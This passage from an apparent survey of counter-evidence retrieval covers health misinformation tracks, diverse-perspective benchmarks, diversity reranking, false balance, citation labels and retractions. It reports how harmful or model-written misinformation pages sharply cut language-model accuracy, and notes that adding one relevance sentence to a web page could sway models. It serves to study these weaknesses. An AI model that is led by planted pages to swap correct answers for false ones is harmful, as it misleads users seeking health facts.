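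### When the opposing pages are the misinformation

A page that opposes a claim is helpful if the claim is false, but often misinformation if it is true. One of TREC's example topics asks whether ibuprofen can worsen COVID-19, and the official answer is no. If a model gives that answer, a system searching for counter-evidence will look for pages warning that ibuprofen makes the disease worse, which the track counts as harmful.

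In 2020 the track actually included a task like this. Teams had to find as many harmful pages as possible in a collection of news articles, while a second task asked them to rank helpful pages above harmful ones. Chaves Lima, Wright and colleagues (2021), in *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020*, used the same misinformation score for both tasks:

score = P(page disagrees with the correct answer) − P(page agrees with it)

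High scores moved a page up the ranking for the first task and down for the second. When a claim is true, searching for pages that oppose it is therefore much like searching for misinformation. A stance classifier can't distinguish misinformation from valid opposing evidence, because a page's stance toward the claim is the same whether or not the claim is true, so the system has to judge correctness separately.

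Vera ranks helpful pages above harmful ones by relying on a predicted answer, but a counter-evidence search that did so would be circular. If it hid every page that contradicted its prediction, the rater would learn nothing from the search beyond the prediction itself. It is probably better to use the prediction as one piece of information and to judge opposing pages mainly by their evidence. A large trial or systematic review that opposes the claim should stay near the top even when the system predicts that the claim is true. A page that offers only an anecdote can go lower, whichever side it takes. Ranking this way would also reduce the risk of false balance.

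Credibility is also an imperfect guide, since the track needed a grade for incorrect pages with excellent credibility. The rater should therefore see each passage's type of source as well as its date.

### Giving helpful and harmful pages to language models

Language models that read retrieved pages are also vulnerable. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence in the Health Domain*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) gave models one page at a time from the track's collections and checked whether the models' answers agreed with the official ones. They used 22 questions about COVID-19 from 2020 and 27 about other health topics from 2021. The table shows the share of answers that agreed when the question was worded neutrally.

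| Model | Questions | No page | Helpful page | Harmful page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2020 | 86.3% | 94.8% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2020 | 86.3% | 95.3% | 70.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2020 | 86.3% | 92.8% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5 | 2021 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2021 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2021 | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% |

One harmful page affected GPT-5's answers about COVID-19 relatively little but roughly halved its accuracy on the 2021 questions. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained the models more carefully to resist misinformation about the pandemic. The difference could also come partly from the pages, since the 2020 collection contains news articles and the 2021 collection covers the wider web. The accuracy figures for questions asked without a page are imprecise because they are based on only 22 or 27 answers. All three models are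 now old, and current ones may be less affected by harmful pages.

When the user's question presupposed the wrong answer, GPT-5's accuracy on the 2021 questions fell to 66.7% without a page and 36.5% with a harmful page, but stayed at 98.7% with a helpful one.

Amirshahi and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 with misinformation pages that a language model had written from scratch to support the wrong answer. On the 2021 questions, worded to favor the right answer, GPT-4.1 was correct only 1.7% of the time when given one of these pages alone. Adding a helpful page raised this to 39.1% when it came first and 45.0% when it came second. The order made little difference, and the model was still wrong more often than right.

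They then used the same eight-to-two split as Pogacar and colleagues' experiment, but with passages instead of whole pages. GPT-4.1 often answered every question correctly when given eight helpful passages and two misleading ones. When eight passages contained the invented misinformation and two were helpful, it answered 4% of the 2021 questions correctly, even when the wording favored the right answer.

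On the 2021 questions, GPT-5 usually answered correctly on its own but usually incorrectly after reading one harmful page. A system that searches for opposing evidence and then lets the model revise its answer could therefore replace correct answers with wrong ones. This is a problem for systems such as FVA-RAG, which discards a draft answer if a single retrieved passage contradicts it strongly enough. Before using such a system, developers should test it on claims known to be true, with harmful pages in the corpus, and count how many correct answers it changes.

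## Retrieving several perspectives on debatable questions

The TREC health questions have official answers, so judges can label a page helpful or harmful. Many questions people ask a model have no such answer. For example, whether a city should ban cars from its center depends partly on facts, such as how much cleaner the air would get, and partly on how people weigh clean air against convenience.

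Two stance labels are poorly suited to questions like this. One passage may oppose the ban because shops would lose customers, another because disabled people depend on their cars, and a third because the traffic would move to the suburbs. A stance classifier would mark all three as refuting, although none proves the ban wrong and a good reply to one doesn't answer the others. If the rater sees three opposing passages that all concern shops, the search has missed most of the case against the ban. Researchers call each distinct reason or viewpoint a perspective.

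### Perspectrum: claims, perspectives and evidence

Chen, Khashabi and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Things from a Different Angle*, built a dataset called Perspectrum around this idea. Each claim, such as "animals should have lawful rights", comes with one-sentence reasons for or against it, called perspectives. One perspective against this claim is that animals have no interest or rationality. Paragraphs of evidence support the perspectives.

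The claims come from three debating websites. Paid annotators checked the stance of each perspective and wrote paraphrases, and a Bing search supplied more sentences. The dataset has 907 claims, 11,164 perspectives and 8,092 evidence paragraphs. Many perspectives make the same point in different words, so the dataset groups equivalent ones, with an average of 2.3 per group. Two sentences can make the same point about one claim and different points about another, so a system can't group them by wording alone.

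On the Perspectrum dataset, a system based on BERT scored 20 to 22 F1 points below human experts at choosing relevant perspectives, labeling their stance and recognizing equivalent ones. It scored only 5 points below them at finding the evidence paragraphs, where people also did poorly. These results are from 2019, and current models would surely do better. The bigger limitation is that Perspectrum supplies the pool of perspectives and evidence, whereas a search on a rater's behalf has to find them.

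### BERDS: coverage on the open web

Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, tested that harder task with BERDS, a benchmark of 3,208 questions based on debate websites and opinion surveys. Each question has a list of perspectives that the search results should cover. GPT-4 wrote most of the lists. A yes/no question gets one statement in favor and one against, while an open question such as "What's the best Twitter/X alternative?" gets one statement for each answer on the debate site Kialo.

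The lists average only 2.3 perspectives, so BERDS mostly tests whether results include both sides, not whether they include several reasons for each. *PerSphere* (2024) comes closer to testing for several reasons, because part of it uses editorials that set out two opposing claims with two to four perspectives supporting each.

Nobody has labeled the passages on the web, so a model has to judge whether a passage contains a given perspective. Chen and Choi trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, to imitate GPT-4's judgments. It agreed with human labels on 87.6% of 542 test pairs, but answering "no" every time would have scored 83.2%. Its F1 of 62.2% is more informative, and works out to a precision of about 64% and a recall of about 60%. The task is also hard for people. When a second person labeled the pairs, their F1 against the first person's labels was 65.8%. An off-the-shelf NLI model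 had an F1 of only 38.5% because it missed about three quarters of the passages that contained the perspective.

The main measure, MRecall@k, is the average score over all questions. A question scores 1 if its first k passages together contain every listed perspective, or at least k of them if the list is longer than k, and 0 otherwise. If a question has two perspectives and all five passages argue for the same one, precision (the share of passages containing any listed perspective) is 100%, but MRecall@5 is 0.

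The table gives MRecall@5 in percent. Sphere is a snapshot of the web with 906 million passages, and the last column uses passages from the top 100 Google results for each question.

| Retriever | Wikipedia | Sphere | Google results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 6.2 | 3.9 | – |
| BM25 | 8.2 | 24.7 | 21.6 |
| Contriever | 14.4 | 30.6 | 26.4 |
| TART | 15.4 | 36.0 | 27.6 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 17.9 | 39.5 | 35.4 |
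| Top 100 from each retriever except NV-Embed-v2, combined | 62.7 | 89.2 | 81.0 |

The best retriever covered every perspective for only 39.5% of the questions, although 67% of the passages it returned contained at least one perspective. The last row suggests that the web corpora contain both sides of most questions and that the retrievers rank one side too low. It probably overstates how often both sides are present, because with hundreds of passages per question the judge has many chances to accept a wrong one.

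When the top five passages covered only one side, it was more often the "yes" side. Chen and Choi also searched Wikipedia with one-sided statements instead of neutral questions, and the results tended to support whichever statement they had used, much as they do when people type slanted queries.

### Reranking for diversity

The older remedy is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which dates from 1998. It builds the list one passage at a time, and at each step takes the passage d with the highest score:

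score(d) = λ × sim(d, question) − (1 − λ) × max sim(d, s)

Here sim is a similarity score, and the maximum is over the passages s already on the list. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance counts relative to novelty.

In an example with invented similarities, passages A and B both argue that the car ban would clean the air, and passage C argues that shops would lose customers.

| Passage | Similarity to the question | Similarity to A |
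|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | – |
| B | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.60 |

An ordinary search for two passages would return A and B. MMR also selects A first, since the list is empty and only relevance counts. With λ = 0.5, B then scores 0.44 − 0.475 = −0.035 and C scores 0.375 − 0.30 = 0.075, so MMR selects C second. With λ = 0.9, B scores 0.697 and C scores 0.615, so MMR selects B instead.

MMR works here because the opposing passage, C, happens to use different words from A. If C had used A's wording to deny that a ban would clean the air, its similarity to A might also be 0.95. Its score at λ = 0.5 would then be −0.10, and MMR would drop it as a repeat of A even though it contradicts A.

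In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared maximal marginal relevance (MMR) with a quota of two supporting passages, two opposing and one neutral. They added accurate but one-sided documents to a corpus and searched it with 210 controversial questions. Claude Opus 4.8 answered each question from five passages, and another model labeled each answer as against (−1), neutral (0) or for (+1). When the added documents all argued against, the average label was −0.325 with the top five search results, −0.148 with MMR and +0.038 with the quota.

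MMR let through slightly fewer of the added documents than the quota did. Passages can differ in wording and argument and still all favor one side. But when the added documents argued in favor, the results for MMR and the quota were too close to tell apart, and the quota had the advantage of searching further down the ranking when one side had too few passages.

A quota needs a good stance classifier, and it doesn't stop both opposing passages from making the same point. A system could sensibly fill the quota by stance and use MMR only among passages on the same side, where it can't penalize a passage for resembling one it contradicts. *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (2026) pursues the same goal more directly by breaking the question into sub-questions and training a retriever to prefer documents that answer a sub-question the earlier documents left open, so similar wording isn't penalized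 in itself.

### One search per perspective

The other remedy changes the queries and leaves the ranking alone. Chen and Choi's version has four steps:

1. GPT-4 lists perspectives on the question, without seeing the benchmark's list.
2. The retriever runs a separate search with each perspective as the query.
3. The system takes the top passage from each search in turn, then the second from each, and so on.
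4. It skips duplicates and stops at five passages.

For the car ban, the queries might be "a ban would clean the air", "shops would lose customers" and "disabled people depend on their cars". Each query is slanted, which is useful here because the retriever tends to return passages that agree with the query.

The table compares both remedies with an ordinary search, in percent.

| Retriever and corpus | MRecall@5: ordinary | MMR | One search per perspective | Precision: ordinary | MMR | One search per perspective |
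|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, Wikipedia | 8.2 | 8.0 | 10.4 | 18.8 | 18.7 | 21.3 |
| Contriever, Wikipedia | 14.4 | 15.5 | 14.8 | 30.9 | 27.9 | 33.2 |
| BM25, Sphere | 24.7 | 25.4 | 26.2 | 46.1 | 45.4 | 44.2 |
| Contriever, Sphere | 30.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 55.3 | 54.4 | 54.9 |
| BM25, Google results | 21.6 | 21.2 | 25.0 | 37.3 | 36.8 | 44.9 |
| Contriever, Google results | 26.4 | 26.6 | 24.8 | 50.5 | 49.3 | 52.6 |

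MMR lowered precision in every row, usually by about a point, and its gains in coverage were small. Separate searches raised coverage in five of the six rows and often raised precision too, but they required a call to GPT-4 and several searches per question. Neither method came close to retrieving all the perspectives the corpora seem to contain.

MMR and multi-query search can both reduce retrieval quality far more on questions that don't call for variety. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested them on 250 biomedical questions. MMR cut recall from 88.7% to 77.5% because it discarded similar passages that held complementary evidence. Multi-query search lowered precision by 13.8 points.

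Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Balance*, found that diversity reranking helps when the search results contain many near-duplicates and the question needs more than one piece of evidence, but hurts when the results contain few near-duplicates. Even when the results contain many, it can miss needed evidence. One of their questions needed an article on the 1925 Birthday Honours, a British honors list, and another on George V. Ordinary search returned five Birthday Honours articles from different years. Reranking with MMR replaced four of them with more varied articles, including ones on Edward VII and a man called George Champagne, but not the one on George V. They suggest diversifying only when the top results hold fewer distinct documents than the question needs. For a debatable question, the number needed could be the number of perspectives.

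Recent work on separate searches has focused on where the queries come from. For *MULTI3IR*, Song, Kim and Kim (2026) collected about 105,000 Stack Exchange questions, such as why so few foods are blue, with about five perspectives on each. They measured the share of perspectives for which the top ten results included a supporting document.

| Queries | MM-Embed | GME-Qwen2 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
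| The question alone | 28.8% | 21.8% | 25.6% |
| Five queries from a small language model | 22.1% | 25.8% | 25.3% |
| Five learned query vectors (SPIN) | 35.2% | 34.0% | 37.8% |
| The listed perspectives themselves | 44.4% | 57.1% | 52.3% |

Searching with the listed perspectives roughly doubled coverage for two of the three retrievers, so the query seems to cause most of the problem. However, the last row overstates the benefit of this approach, because Song and colleagues had used the same perspectives as queries when they collected the documents. Searching with five queries written by a language model hardly helped, even after the model was trained on such lists. The model had only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might write better queries.

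SPIN needs no language model at search time. It adds each of five learned vectors separately to the retriever's internal representation of the question, which produces five query vectors. In the paper that introduced it, SPIN raised coverage in the top ten results from 84.3% to 86.9% with Qwen3-VL on the part of BERDS that comes from debate arguments. That test counted matches with known documents, so the figures aren't comparable with MRecall@5.

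In *Beyond Single Embeddings*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) also trained a retriever to produce several query vectors. This improved on a single vector by a relative 4% and 21% on two sets of factual questions with several answers. The gains were larger where the right documents lay far apart, so that one vector couldn't be close to all of them.

### False balance

Perspectrum and BERDS start from questions that people already debate. Chen, Khashabi and colleagues note that a practical system would first have to separate disputed claims from those with a straightforward answer, a problem they set aside. A system that skips this step will look for perspectives against any claim, including that the climate is warming, and will find them on the web. If it then gives them as much space as the evidence in favor, it creates false balance.

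Journalists have argued about balancing opposing views for decades, and *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* notes that the BBC has repeatedly been criticized for pairing experts with contrarians. In *When Fairness Is Flawed*, Imundo and Rapp (2022) tested how this affects readers in three experiments about climate change. People who read a contrarian view thought that experts agreed less than they do, even when the consensus view appeared beside it. This happened whether or not the contrarian had any expertise, so showing each source's credentials may not prevent it.

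Some participants then read a statement saying which side the evidence favors. According to Northwestern University (2022), where Rapp works, emphasizing the agreement among experts reduced the weight participants gave to climate change deniers. A panel that shows a rater one passage for a claim and one against, without such a statement, closely resembles the pairing that misled people.

The language model may be less of a problem than the panel. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) questioned three open models about climate change, vaccines and evolution as a skeptical user would, and the models did not shift toward false balance.

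### Equal space or space in proportion to evidence

The case for equal space is strongest for questions of value. No trial can show how much a clean street is worth to someone who needs a car, so there is no weight of evidence to report on that point. Counting the pages on each side is no better a guide here than it was for health treatments. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026), a survey of research on the subject, adds the democratic argument that showing diverse views keeps some opinions from being underrepresented. Equal space also corrects for the retrievers' tendency to favor "yes". In Yang and colleagues' test on a corpus with no added documents, combining a quota with an instruction to weigh both sides raised ratings of the answers' coverage of the arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, with little change in accuracy.

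On questions of fact, giving both sides equal space misinforms readers when the evidence is lopsided. Rapp argues in Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* that readers often lack the time or skill to evaluate the evidence, so they need to hear about a consensus where there is one. The main objection is that a consensus can be wrong, and readers who never see the dissenting evidence can't notice. Proportionate coverage can still include a strong opposing study, with a sentence on how it compares with the rest of the evidence.

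That sentence matters more than the number of passages, because three passages can't show a 97-to-3 split. Writing it requires measuring how the evidence divides. *Beyond True or False* (2025) describes a system that breaks a claim into aspects, finds the perspectives on each in a collection of papers, and estimates the consensus from the passages that support each perspective. Counting passages would give a small survey as much weight as VITAL, the large vitamin D trial, so a systematic review is a better basis where one exists. Without one, the system should say it doesn't know how the evidence divides. As with predicted health answers, the model that wrote the answer shouldn't decide whether the matter is settled.

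Many questions require a system both to weigh evidence and to present several positions. For example, whether schools should require a vaccine depends on whether the vaccine is safe and effective, and on how far a state may override parents. A system could split the question, reporting the weight of evidence on the first part and giving the main positions on the second equal space. If it used a single quota for the whole question, a passage claiming that the vaccine causes autism could take one of the places reserved for opposing views, and the argument about parents' rights might never appear.

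## Checking how later work treated a cited paper

The searches described so far start from a claim or a question, but when an answer cites a research paper, a system can also start from that paper and look at what later researchers wrote about it. Citation databases list the later papers that cite it, so the system doesn't have to match the claim's wording. For example, a trial report that contradicts the 2012 meta-analysis of vitamin D may share few words with a model's summary of that meta-analysis. If the report cites the meta-analysis, the system can still find the report and the sentence containing the citation. The system can also check whether the journal has since withdrawn the cited paper.

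### Labeling the sentences that cite a paper

The best-known service of this kind is scite, described by Nicholson, Mordaunt and colleagues (2021). It searches the full text of scientific articles for sentences that cite other papers, extracts them with the surrounding text, and identifies the cited papers. A neural network then labels each citation as supporting, contrasting or mentioning. By 2021 scite had processed more than 25 million articles and labeled more than 880 million citations. Users can read the citing sentences as well as the labels, so they can catch some of the classifier's mistakes.

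The task resembles the stance classification described earlier, but the labels are narrower than they sound. A supporting or contrasting citation has to come with evidence or a scientific argument. Rife, Nicholson and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Bakker et al*, give these examples, shortened here:

| What the citing sentence reports | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with an extra chromosome showed similar abnormalities, "in agreement with previous work" | Supporting | New evidence that agrees |
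| "In contrast to several studies", anxious and other participants showed no difference in brain activity | Contrasting | New evidence that differs |
| The amygdala is a key structure for processing emotion | Mentioning | Background only |
| A "now-discredited article" linking vaccination to autism put many parents off vaccines | Mentioning | Criticism without new evidence |

The last row shows how a counter-evidence search could miss a warning. If a model had quoted the autism article, a rater would need to see the phrase "now-discredited", but scite labels that sentence "mentioning", the same label it gives background remarks. A system that uses these labels should therefore also search the "mentioning" sentences for words like "discredited" and "retracted".

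The labels also apply to a whole paper, while a rater is judging one claim. A later study could dispute the meta-analysis's minimum effective dose without disputing its result for hip fractures, so the system still has to compare each contrasting sentence with the claim.

### Why contrasting citations are rare

Slides from scite (2019) show that, of about 309 million citations, 94.9% were mentioning, 4.3% supporting and 0.75% contradicting, a category the company later renamed contrasting. Only 35% of articles had a supporting or contradicting citation, so the service had neither kind to show for most papers that a model might cite.

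This is partly because researchers mostly cite papers to give background or credit, and many avoid openly criticizing colleagues who may review their next paper. Someone who gets a different result can describe it without naming the earlier study, or not cite the study at all, and then following citations won't reveal the disagreement. The requirement for evidence or argument excludes more cases. Many articles are also behind paywalls, and a program can't label sentences in an article it can't read.

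The classifier is also least accurate on contrasting citations, the label that matters most here. According to HKUST Library's *Now on Trial* (2021), the developers reported accuracy scores of 97% for mentioning, 64% for supporting and 59% for contrasting citations. As with stance classifiers, false alarms are a problem. With the 2019 proportions, if just 1% of mentions were mislabeled as contrasting, they would outnumber the real contrasting citations.

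An independent test gave much worse results. *Evaluating the Accuracy of scite, a Smart Citation Index* (Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown, 2023) started from 324 citations of retracted papers in systematic reviews, but only 98 had a label in scite.

| Label | scite | Human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2 | 42 |
| Mentioning | 96 | 39 |
| Contrasting | 0 | 17 |

Rife and colleagues, who all work for and own shares in scite's parent company, replied that the test had used different definitions. They said Bakker's team counted a citation as supporting if the review didn't mention the retraction, which indicates what the reviewers knew, not whether they had new evidence. Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Authors’ Reply to Rife et al*, answered that this misdescribed their method. They said they had counted a citation as supporting when the review included the retracted study in the evidence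 it pooled or summarized, and as contrasting when the reviewers treated the study as unreliable.

The definitions do differ, so the test doesn't measure well how accurately scite applies its own labels. It better shows what a rater would learn from them. Human readers found 17 cases in which a review had raised serious doubts about a paper, and scite's labels revealed none of them. But retracted papers in systematic reviews are an unusual sample, so the results may not hold for ordinary citations. Current language models would probably label citing sentences more accurately than a classifier from 2021, but they would still find no criticism of a paper if nobody had published any.

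### How a retraction reaches the reader

A retraction is easier for a program to detect than a critical sentence, because journals announce it formally. The announcement has to pass through several hands before it appears beside a model's citation:

1. The journal publishes a retraction notice, usually with its own DOI, the permanent identifier that most papers carry.
2. The publisher sends a record linking the notice to the original paper's DOI to Crossref, the organization that registers most DOIs for research papers.
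3. Retraction Watch, a news site about retractions, collects notices separately, which picks up some that publishers never reported properly. Pages such as Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) link to the resulting database, which Crossref hosts.
4. A tool looks up the DOI of each cited paper in these data and shows a warning if it finds a match.

The longest delay often comes before the journal retracts the paper. Rife and colleagues quote a review that discusses a 2007 diabetes paper retracted in 2016. Of the paper's 490 citations, 432 came before the retraction, when no retraction alert could have warned anyone. After a retraction, the publisher may be slow to send the record, and a tool that uses an old copy of the data will miss recent notices.

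Matching can also fail when a reference has no DOI, because the tool has to compare titles and different papers can have nearly the same one. In 2014 a research team retracted its own study of magnesium in mice with Alzheimer's disease after finding errors, and apparently published a corrected version that year under almost the same title in another journal. In their reply, Rife and colleagues presented the later paper as retracted, and Bakker and colleagues pointed out the probable mix-up. A program that matches titles loosely could make the same mistake. The tool could also miss a warning when a model cites a preprint or another copy with its own identifier, because that copy may not carry the warning attached to the journal's version.

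Looking up whether a paper has been retracted works well for older retractions. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) drew 400 papers at random from those retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex, an open catalog of research, held 397 of them and flagged 392 as retracted. Yet 212 of the 397 had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The warnings were available, but the citing authors had missed them, ignored them or cited the papers for some other reason.

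### Retractions, corrections and expressions of concern

Journals issue three main kinds of notice, and a tool shouldn't reduce them all to one red flag.

| Notice | What it means | What follows for a claim that cites the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Part of the paper was wrong, but the journal still stands behind the rest | Check whether the correction affects the quoted finding; if not, the support remains |
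| Expression of concern | The journal has serious doubts that it hasn't resolved, often during an investigation | Treat the support as uncertain and look for independent evidence |
| Retraction | The journal has withdrawn the paper, usually because its findings are unreliable | Stop counting the paper as support, and read the notice for the reason |

Even a retraction removes a reason to believe the claim without showing that it's false. For example, the title of the magnesium study's corrected version still reports that magnesium prevented the loss of synapses and reversed cognitive deficits in the mice. Journals also retract papers for plagiarism or duplicate publication, and the data in those papers may still be sound. But if a paper was retracted because its data were invented, and the answer cites nothing else, the claim has no support left.

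A systematic review doesn't get its own retraction notice when a trial it includes is later retracted, so an alert on the review alone can miss the problem. In Bakker and colleagues' sample, 42 of the 98 labeled citations came from reviews that had used the retracted study as evidence, though some of those reviews may have appeared before the retraction. When a model cites a review or meta-analysis, the tool should check the included studies too.

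### AI systems that rely on retracted papers

Language models seldom mention a paper's known problems from memory. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to evaluate the quality of 217 papers with retractions or other known problems, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.

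The model might have been able to identify the retractions but not mentioned them because nobody asked. Thelwall (2026), *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested this by asking three models directly about 161 high-profile retracted papers, without web access. GPT OSS 120B recognized 18% of them as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. When the models recognized a retraction, the details they gave were usually wrong.

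The training data is part of the cause. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* estimates that about a third of the 38,422 retracted papers it looked for are in peS2o, a collection of papers for training language models. For 79% of the papers in a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

In Thelwall's test, models given the full text of papers that no journal had retracted wrongly called a paper retracted in only 0.11% of the answers that followed the requested format. Asking a model to look for flaws would not replace a lookup, because when Thelwall asked whether published papers contained "clear errors", Gemma answered yes for at least 97% of the papers in every journal.

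Tools that search the web or a database could check whether a paper has been retracted, but often don't. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers, including the ten most cited retracted papers. For each paper, they requested an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether and why it was retracted.

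| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Papers included in topic overviews without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three, which are marketed for research, did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools rely on their own databases, which aren't updated often enough, but the experiment couldn't confirm this. The overview figures may overstate how well some tools did, because leaving out a retracted paper counted as correct even if the tool had failed to find it.

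In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) wrote one question for each of 93 retracted stem cell papers, asking which study had reached that paper's conclusion. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in about 46 of them. Grok 3 based 69 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 32. DeepSeek based only one answer on a retracted paper, mainly because it invented references in 82 answers. Naming the retracted paper was the right response to these questions, so the error was leaving out the warning, which ChatGPT did in more than a third of these answers and Grok in more than half.

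These systems are now old, but the problem persists. *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, October 2026) reports that ChatGPT, when asked for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste, recommended a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink as the most directly relevant. It didn't mention that the journal had retracted the paper nine years earlier, in April 2017. One example can't show how often this happens.

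*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes including such failures in the scores of AI systems that do research:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations offered as support)

An answer with 20 supporting citations, one of which is retracted but not flagged, would score 0.95. Retractions are rare, so a system that never checks for them could still average about 0.998 on ordinary questions. The measure is therefore useful only on topics where retractions are common.

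The system can easily fix this for a rater by looking up every citation after the model has written its answer and attaching any notice it finds, without relying on the model's memory.

### ContraCrow: checking every claim in a paper

Both citation labels and retraction notices depend on someone having responded to the paper. ContraCrow, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, instead took the paper's claims and searched the rest of the literature for contradictions. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge*, describe how it worked:

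1. A language model extracted claims from each part of the paper, and a second pass kept those that were clear and general enough to test.
2. A search agent, PaperQA2, looked for relevant papers for each claim, following citations as well as keywords.
3. A model read the best passages and placed the claim on an 11-point scale from explicit agreement to explicit contradiction. A score of 8 or more counted as a contradiction.

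In 93 randomly chosen biology papers, ContraCrow extracted about 35 claims per paper and flagged 6.85% of them, an average of 2.34 per paper. One flagged claim, from a 2010 paper, was that colorectal cancer patients with more of a protein called LEF1 survived longer. A 2011 study found the reverse. Another was that a protein occurs only in the fluid inside cells, but later work found it in other parts of the cell. The second claim went out of date through ordinary scientific progress, but a rater would still want to know that it had.

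Experts then judged 100 of the flagged claims. They saw ContraCrow's reasoning and the passages it cited, and agreed with its conclusion on 70% of the claims, which works out to 1.64 contradictions per paper. Higher scores were no more reliable, since the experts also agreed with ContraCrow on 70% of the claims it scored 9 or 10.

Seeing ContraCrow's reasoning may have swayed the evaluators, so Skarlinski and colleagues ran a blind version with 30 claims, 20 that ContraCrow had flagged and 10 that it had not. Five experts read the same passages as ContraCrow but did not see its reasoning or verdict. They agreed with each other on 76% of the claims and with ContraCrow on 60%. Tossing a coin would have given about 50% agreement. Skarlinski and colleagues suspect that ContraCrow was overconfident.

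They call 1.64 a lower bound on the number of contradictions per paper that experts would confirm. The blind result makes that doubtful, and so does a test on statements known to be right or wrong. In that test, ContraCrow flagged 7% of the correct statements, almost the same share as in real papers. If it wrongly flagged real claims at the same rate, nearly all of the 2.34 contradictions it reported per paper could be mistakes. The experts' 70% agreement suggests that fewer were mistakes, but only the blind judgments are free of ContraCrow's influence. The same test implies that ContraCrow found only about half of the wrong statements, so it probably missed real contradictions too.

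The closest later test is the BioGen task described earlier. Its precision scores are much lower, but they aren't comparable with the 70%, which covers only claims that ContraCrow flagged. ContraCrow used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge the passages, and current models would probably do better.

A PaperQA2 query cost $1 to $3 in 2024, so checking all 35 claims in a paper would have cost $35 to $105. A rater usually needs to check only the one claim the model took from the paper.

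## How language models weigh conflicting documents

After a search finds passages for and against a claim, a language model often processes them first and shows the rater only a summary or a verdict. The rater then relies on how the model weighed the passages, which can depend on their order or on what the model learned in training.

### Why documents conflict

Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when two retrieved documents contradict each other, or when a document contradicts what the model learned in training. A rater who opens the sources can notice the first kind, but with the second kind the rater has nowhere to look up what the model learned.

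How a model should answer depends on why the documents disagree. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) collected 458 queries with about nine Google results each. Annotators sorted the queries by how the results related to one another.

| Relation between the results | Example query | What the model should do | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly | 161 |
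| The question is ambiguous, and the answers are compatible | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Combine the answers without presenting a debate | 115 |
| Opinions or research findings really differ | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | Summarize each side neutrally | 115 |
| Some results are out of date | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Prefer the newest information | 62 |
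| Some results are wrong | When did season 5 of Prison Break come out? | Ignore the wrong ones | 5 |

The queries came from datasets chosen because they were likely to produce conflicts, so the counts don't show how common each type is on the web.

The type of conflict isn't always obvious. The 2012 meta-analysis of vitamin D and the later VITAL trial tested different treatments in different people, so a reader could accept both results. They are compatible answers to an ambiguous question, and the best response would explain who might benefit. A model might instead assume that the older paper is out of date and drop it, or present the two as opposing camps.

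### What models found convincing in 2024

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models a disputed yes/no question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with one web passage arguing for each answer. They paired each passage with at least five opposing ones, showed each pair in both orders, and defined the passage's win rate as how often the model's answer agreed with it.

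They then had a language model edit the passages that argued for "yes". Adding scientific references or more information, or making the tone more objective, left the win rate about the same or lowered it. The win rate rose substantially when a sentence at the top stated that the text was about the question. For every model tested except GPT-4, passages more similar to the question won more often.

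Wan and colleagues concluded that models rely too much on relevance and largely ignore features that people use to judge credibility. This conclusion is slightly too harsh. A language model wrote the added references, so ignoring them may have been sensible. The passages also lacked their web addresses and dates, and the models could answer only yes or no. Still, a website owner could exploit the models' reliance on relevance by adding one sentence.

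### Newer models and the reliability of sources

The closest test of current models addresses a related question. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 fictional scenarios, many of them with two sources that disagree. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. They asked the model which source had the better record and, separately, which account it accepted. They then swapped the two records and measured how much the model's choices changed.

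| Model | Identified the better record | Shift when the records were swapped (points) | Shift when the text order changed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.2 |
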